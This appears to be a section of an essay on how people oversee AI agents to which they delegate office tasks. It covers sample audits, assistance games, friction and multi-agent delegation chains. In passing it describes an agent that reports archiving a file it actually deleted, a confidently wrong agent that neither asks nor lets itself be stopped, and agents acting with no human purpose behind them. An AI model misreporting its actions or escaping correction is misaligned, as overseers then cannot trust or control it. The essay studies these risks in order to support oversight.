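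### Deciding what to hand over

She also has to decide whether to delegate the task at all. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who write about the ethics of AI, think people should keep this choice even if they give up many others. They argue that people may hand over a decision when the benefits outweigh the loss of control, but should be able to take it back. They call this meta-autonomy, or a "decide-to-delegate" model.

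Deciding once whether to delegate a task takes little attention, because one choice replaces a thousand. But the power to take the task back is of little use if nobody in the office can still do it. Delegation can also happen without anyone choosing it, as when an employer turns an agent on by default and the staff gradually stop sorting files.

The framework by Tomašev and colleagues suggests two considerations for this choice. First, negotiating a task and verifying the result take time and effort, so elaborate safeguards may not be worthwhile for a short, predictable task with little at stake. Second, success can be a matter of preference. Someone who wants an attractive logo usually has to see several versions and respond to each. Deciding which rejected drafts contain ideas worth saving also depends on preference, so the office worker would do better to make that decision and let the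 agent remove duplicate files.

### Taking the task back for a while

One way to keep a person attentive is to give some of the work back to her. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in the same kind of flight simulation as the earlier gauge experiments, with automation again monitoring the gauges. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, people took them over only if they had been monitoring the automation poorly. In the comparison groups, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

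All the groups detected few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. Two groups then took over the gauges for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes. This fairly small amount of extra work therefore improved their monitoring for the rest of the experiment.

It is less clear why this worked. Doing the job may have refreshed people's knowledge of the gauges or reminded them that things go wrong. But the change of activity alone may have helped, since the comparison groups had no such change and Mackworth's participants recovered after a break. Researchers could test whether the manual work itself matters by giving another group ten minutes of an unrelated task. The experiment also can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day.

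Other laboratory results favour sharing the work between person and machine. Johnson (2025) cites experiments by Kaber and Endsley in which both adaptive automation and intermediate levels of automation improved performance and supported situation awareness, compared with fully manual or fully automatic control. According to Johnson, a central design choice is who can change the allocation of work, and when. If the machine controls the allocation, it may hand over the task at a bad moment, while a person in control has to notice her own lapses in attention, which is hard to do during a lapse. A fixed schedule avoids both problems but does not adjust to how busy she is.

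*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2013) describes handing a task back and forth between person and machine as a problematic long-term strategy, because performance suffers whenever people take up manual control or give it up. This can be serious in an aircraft, which keeps moving while the pilot works out what it is doing. The office worker could sort every tenth batch of files herself whenever she has time, because the files don't change in the meantime.

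Tomašev and colleagues would use the same method to preserve skill. They suggest a system should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to a machine, and accept a small loss of efficiency. For junior staff, it would choose tasks slightly beyond what they can already do and gradually withdraw the agent's help. This is a reasonable response to the evidence that people learn less when a machine does the work, though Tomašev and colleagues don't report testing it.

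### Machines that ask

If the agent could tell when it was uncertain what the office worker wanted, she would need to pay attention only then. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed a mathematical version of this idea, now often called an assistance game. In the game, a person and a machine both score according to what the person wants. The machine starts with a range of possibilities for what that is and narrows them by observing what she says and does. It therefore has a reason to ask her questions and to let her stop it, because her wish to stop it is evidence that it has misjudged what she wants.

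An example with invented numbers shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose that deleting a draft is worth 1 to the office worker, deleting a contract costs her 20, and leaving a file alone is worth nothing. Let *p* be the chance, on the agent's evidence, that a file is a contract, and let *c* be the cost to her of answering a question. If the agent deletes the file without asking, the expected value is

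(1 − *p*) − 20*p*.

If it asks and she answers correctly, it deletes only drafts, and the expected value is

(1 − *p*) − *c*.

Asking is therefore better than deleting outright when *c* is less than 20*p*. If *c* is 0.1, the agent should ask once *p* exceeds 0.5 per cent. When *p* passes 90 per cent, it should leave the file alone, because the burden of a question would outweigh the expected benefit of the deletion.

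This assumes that she reads the question properly. Suppose she is so tired that she approves the deletion of 60 per cent of the contracts the agent asks about. A question then prevents an expected loss of only 8*p*, so asking is better than deleting outright only when *p* exceeds 1.25 per cent. An agent that accounted for this would delete, without asking, a file with a 1 per cent chance of being a contract. That choice follows from the numbers, but she probably hoped the agent would ask when it was unsure.

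A more serious difficulty is that the agent asks only if it suspects a problem. If a contract has a misleading name, the agent may put *p* close to zero and never ask. A machine that is confident and wrong has little more reason to ask, or to let someone stop it, than a machine with a fixed goal. The simplest version of the game also assumes one person who already knows what she wants, but the folder belongs to a team whose members will decide some of what they want only during the work.

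Today's agents sometimes ask for clarification, but developers don't generally build them by solving games of this kind. The mathematics explains why uncertainty about a person's aims could make a machine more cautious, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular agent will ask at the right time.

### Friction, rotation and where to look

Mitchell and colleagues want designers to use "strategic friction", which makes people stop and think at chosen moments. A system could have the overseer record her own decision before seeing the agent's. It could let her choose whether to see the agent's answer, or ask her what assumption her approval rests on. It could also group related actions so that she judges a whole unit of work rather than each action separately.

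Too much friction would again leave people with so many requests that they approve them unread. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the amount of friction to depend on context. An agent would work without interruption when stakes or uncertainty are low, and the system would require a justification or manual action when something unexpected happened. This uses less attention, but the system has to recognise unexpected events, including those that look ordinary, such as a misnamed contract.

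To deal with tiredness, people can take enforced breaks, share long tasks in shifts, or alternate between working with AI and without it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks and rotations work even when an overseer's judgement has already declined, because they don't rely on her noticing the decline. However, someone who takes over a shift lacks the picture of the current state that Bainbridge's operators came in early to build up. He also wasn't there when the office worker gave the agent her instruction, so she needs to write down its purpose for both of them.

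The paper doesn't test these proposals on people supervising agents. It mentions initial evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave the friction out. Measuring how carefully people review can also backfire. If a manager tracks how long each review takes, staff may leave the window open while they do something else, and their employer could use the records to monitor them for other purposes.

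Adding a second overseer is a common alternative, but people who share a job may each put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. According to *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, this can cancel the benefit of a second person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the team then had an advantage over one person. An office with two reviewers should therefore record what each of them catches.

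An overseer with limited time also needs to know where to look. Passi and Singh describe how the lead researcher in the fly laboratory checked an analysis of leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. The office worker could likewise look at how many files the agent has removed for each client, and stop it if a current client appears. A check like this takes seconds, but it catches only mistakes that show up in the chosen signal, and the leg graph could miss a one-frame shift in the labels.

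### Checking a sample afterwards

An audit lets the office worker choose when to pay attention. Suppose each run of the agent has a 1 per cent chance of departing from her intent. If she inspects *n* runs, the chance that at least one of them shows a departure is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance of finding at least one failure is about 39 per cent if she inspects 50 runs and about 95 per cent if she inspects 300. She therefore learns rather little from finding nothing wrong in 50 runs, because that would happen about 61 per cent of the time even at this failure rate.

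The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that she recognises every departure. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed roughly 40 per cent of hidden errors. If she recognises departures at that rate, inspecting 300 runs gives her about a 70 per cent chance of finding one, and she would need to inspect about 750 to reach 95 per cent.

A person who runs an agent nightly would take most of a year to accumulate 300 runs, but a company whose staff start 10,000 runs a month could sample 300 at once. At the same failure rate, about 100 of the month's runs would be departures, and an inspector who missed nothing in the sample would find about three of them, leaving 97 undiscovered. Three examples may be enough to show what is wrong with an instruction, and someone can then search for similar cases. But auditing a sample protects people from a particular mistake only if it leads someone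 to that mistake in time to undo the harm. If the company empties its archive every 30 days, an audit every three months comes too late for most of the files.

The company should choose at least part of the sample at random, because otherwise it can't estimate how often the agent fails. It can choose the rest from runs in which the agent touched sensitive files or did something unusual, since each inspection there is likely to find more failures.

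The auditor also has to look at how the agent worked, because the fly analysis that used one fly to represent the group would have passed a check of its results. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it. They consider the agent's own account of its reasoning a poor substitute. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, which would expose an agent that reported archiving a file it had deleted.

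### Choosing a combination

| Arrangement | Attention it takes | Main support | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating purpose and limits | Careful thought before the work | Military practice with people | The agent misreads the purpose, or the person omits a limit |
| Reviewing a plan | A few minutes before the work | Military practice with people | The plan hides the hard choices, or the agent changes it |
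| Restricting permissions | Almost none once in place | Works even if the agent misunderstands | Covers only what software can check |
| Taking the task back at intervals | Short periods of full effort | Experiments in simulators | Handovers are costly, and the benefit may fade |
| Having the machine ask | Brief answers, at times the machine chooses | A mathematical argument | The machine is confident and wrong, or the person is too tired to answer well |
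| Friction and rotation | Effort at chosen moments | Research on other systems | People dislike the friction, or find ways round it |
| Auditing a sample | Time afterwards, when convenient | Probability theory | Misses most individual mistakes, and comes too late for permanent harm |

The arrangements fail for different reasons, so combining them can be much safer than relying on any one. For the shared folder, a good combination would be a written purpose, permission to archive but not to delete, and an occasional audit before anyone empties the archive. That might take the office worker half an hour at the start and a few minutes a week afterwards. She could also sort a few files by hand to keep her knowledge of the folder up to date.

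When an action can't be undone, more depends on the limits the person delegating sets beforehand and on the agent stopping to ask, because an audit can't, for example, retrieve money sent to the wrong person. If she also can't say clearly what she wants, she has a good reason to do the task herself.

### When agents delegate to agents

Machines can do some of the checking. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *Responsibility, Habit, and Control*, gives the examples of an automated intersection manager, which grants or refuses cars' requests to pass, and software that looks for market abuse by trading programs. Such systems save human attention and can work faster than any person. But they have a fairly definite standard to apply, since cars must not collide and the law defines market abuse. The folder has no such standard until somebody says what she wants from it. A checking agent that has only the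 words "clear the old files" may approve deleting the contracts for the same reason that the first agent chose to delete them. Dodig-Crnkovic adds that layers of machines make it harder to trace the cause of a failure, and that the people involved may feel less accountable.

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues published a framework meant to manage delegation along whole chains of people and agents. The delegator, which may itself be an agent, first divides a task into smaller and smaller parts until someone can verify each part's result. It then chooses who will do each part by comparing candidates' abilities, costs and records. Before work starts, the two sides agree on the recipient's role and limits and on how the delegator will monitor progress.

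The delegator can reassign a part of the task if circumstances change or the work goes badly, and may do so automatically when the failed part is reversible. If the failed part is both irreversible and critical, the system has to stop or call a person. Each agent passes on only the access the next one needs, so an agent that can edit a whole folder might let another read a single file. Each agent also checks the work it has handed on, is responsible for it, and sends a signed record back up the chain.

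Two of the framework's ideas directly concern intent. The first is the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions people follow without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to question a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in its context. The second is the "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from the person at the top.

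The longer the chain of agents, the more likely a limit is to get lost. If each of five handovers preserves one of the office worker's limits 95 per cent of the time, the limit reaches the last agent only about 77 per cent of the time. Sending her original statement of purpose to every agent would avoid some of this loss. Similarly, under US Army doctrine, commanders should state their intent clearly enough for leaders two levels down to understand it.

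The framework is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that widely used protocols for connecting agents lack several of the features it needs. It would relieve people of much of the watching but require them to specify more. It also relies heavily on verifying parts of a task, which doesn't verify the whole. The signed contracts, for example, would pass checks that every file an agent moved was more than two years old, that every copy was complete and that nothing left the company's system.

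### If nobody has to operate anything

All these arrangements give people some part in the work, but one view within ergonomics, the study of people at work, is that people may not be needed for much longer. Machines have already taken over the moment-to-moment control of many processes and left people to supervise. The next steps would be to remove people from supervision, then maintenance, and perhaps eventually design. Some mines already operate without miners, and some dairy farms without farmers. Businesses care what work costs but not who or what does it, and they redesign workplaces to suit machines, so some future workplaces might have no room for people. On this view, people are confident that they will always be necessary because they habitually put themselves at the centre of events.

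The history of automation supports this view for many tasks. Few passengers want lift operators back. The evidence on vigilance and unused skills also partly supports it, because removing a person who watches badly may lose very little. But engineers can arrange lifts and mines so that few surprises occur, and success there doesn't show that machines can do without people where aims are vague or still forming. Commercial pressure can explain why companies remove people from a process without justifying the decision.

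Lifts also show that people can direct a machine without operating it. A passenger chooses the floor and can change her mind on the way. She can do this easily because her aim is simple and she can tell at once whether the lift has met it. If people stopped operating machines altogether, they could still decide what the machines were for, set limits and change both. For anything more complicated than a lift, though, they would have to understand the results well enough to know when to ask for something different.

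A stronger version of the view is that the motives behind work may come to lie in large systems of organisations and machines rather than in individual people. One agent might then clear the folder because another needed the space, though no person had asked for the space or the clearing. If no person could say what the clearing was for or stop it by changing their mind, nobody would be delegating to the agents, even though they were still working.
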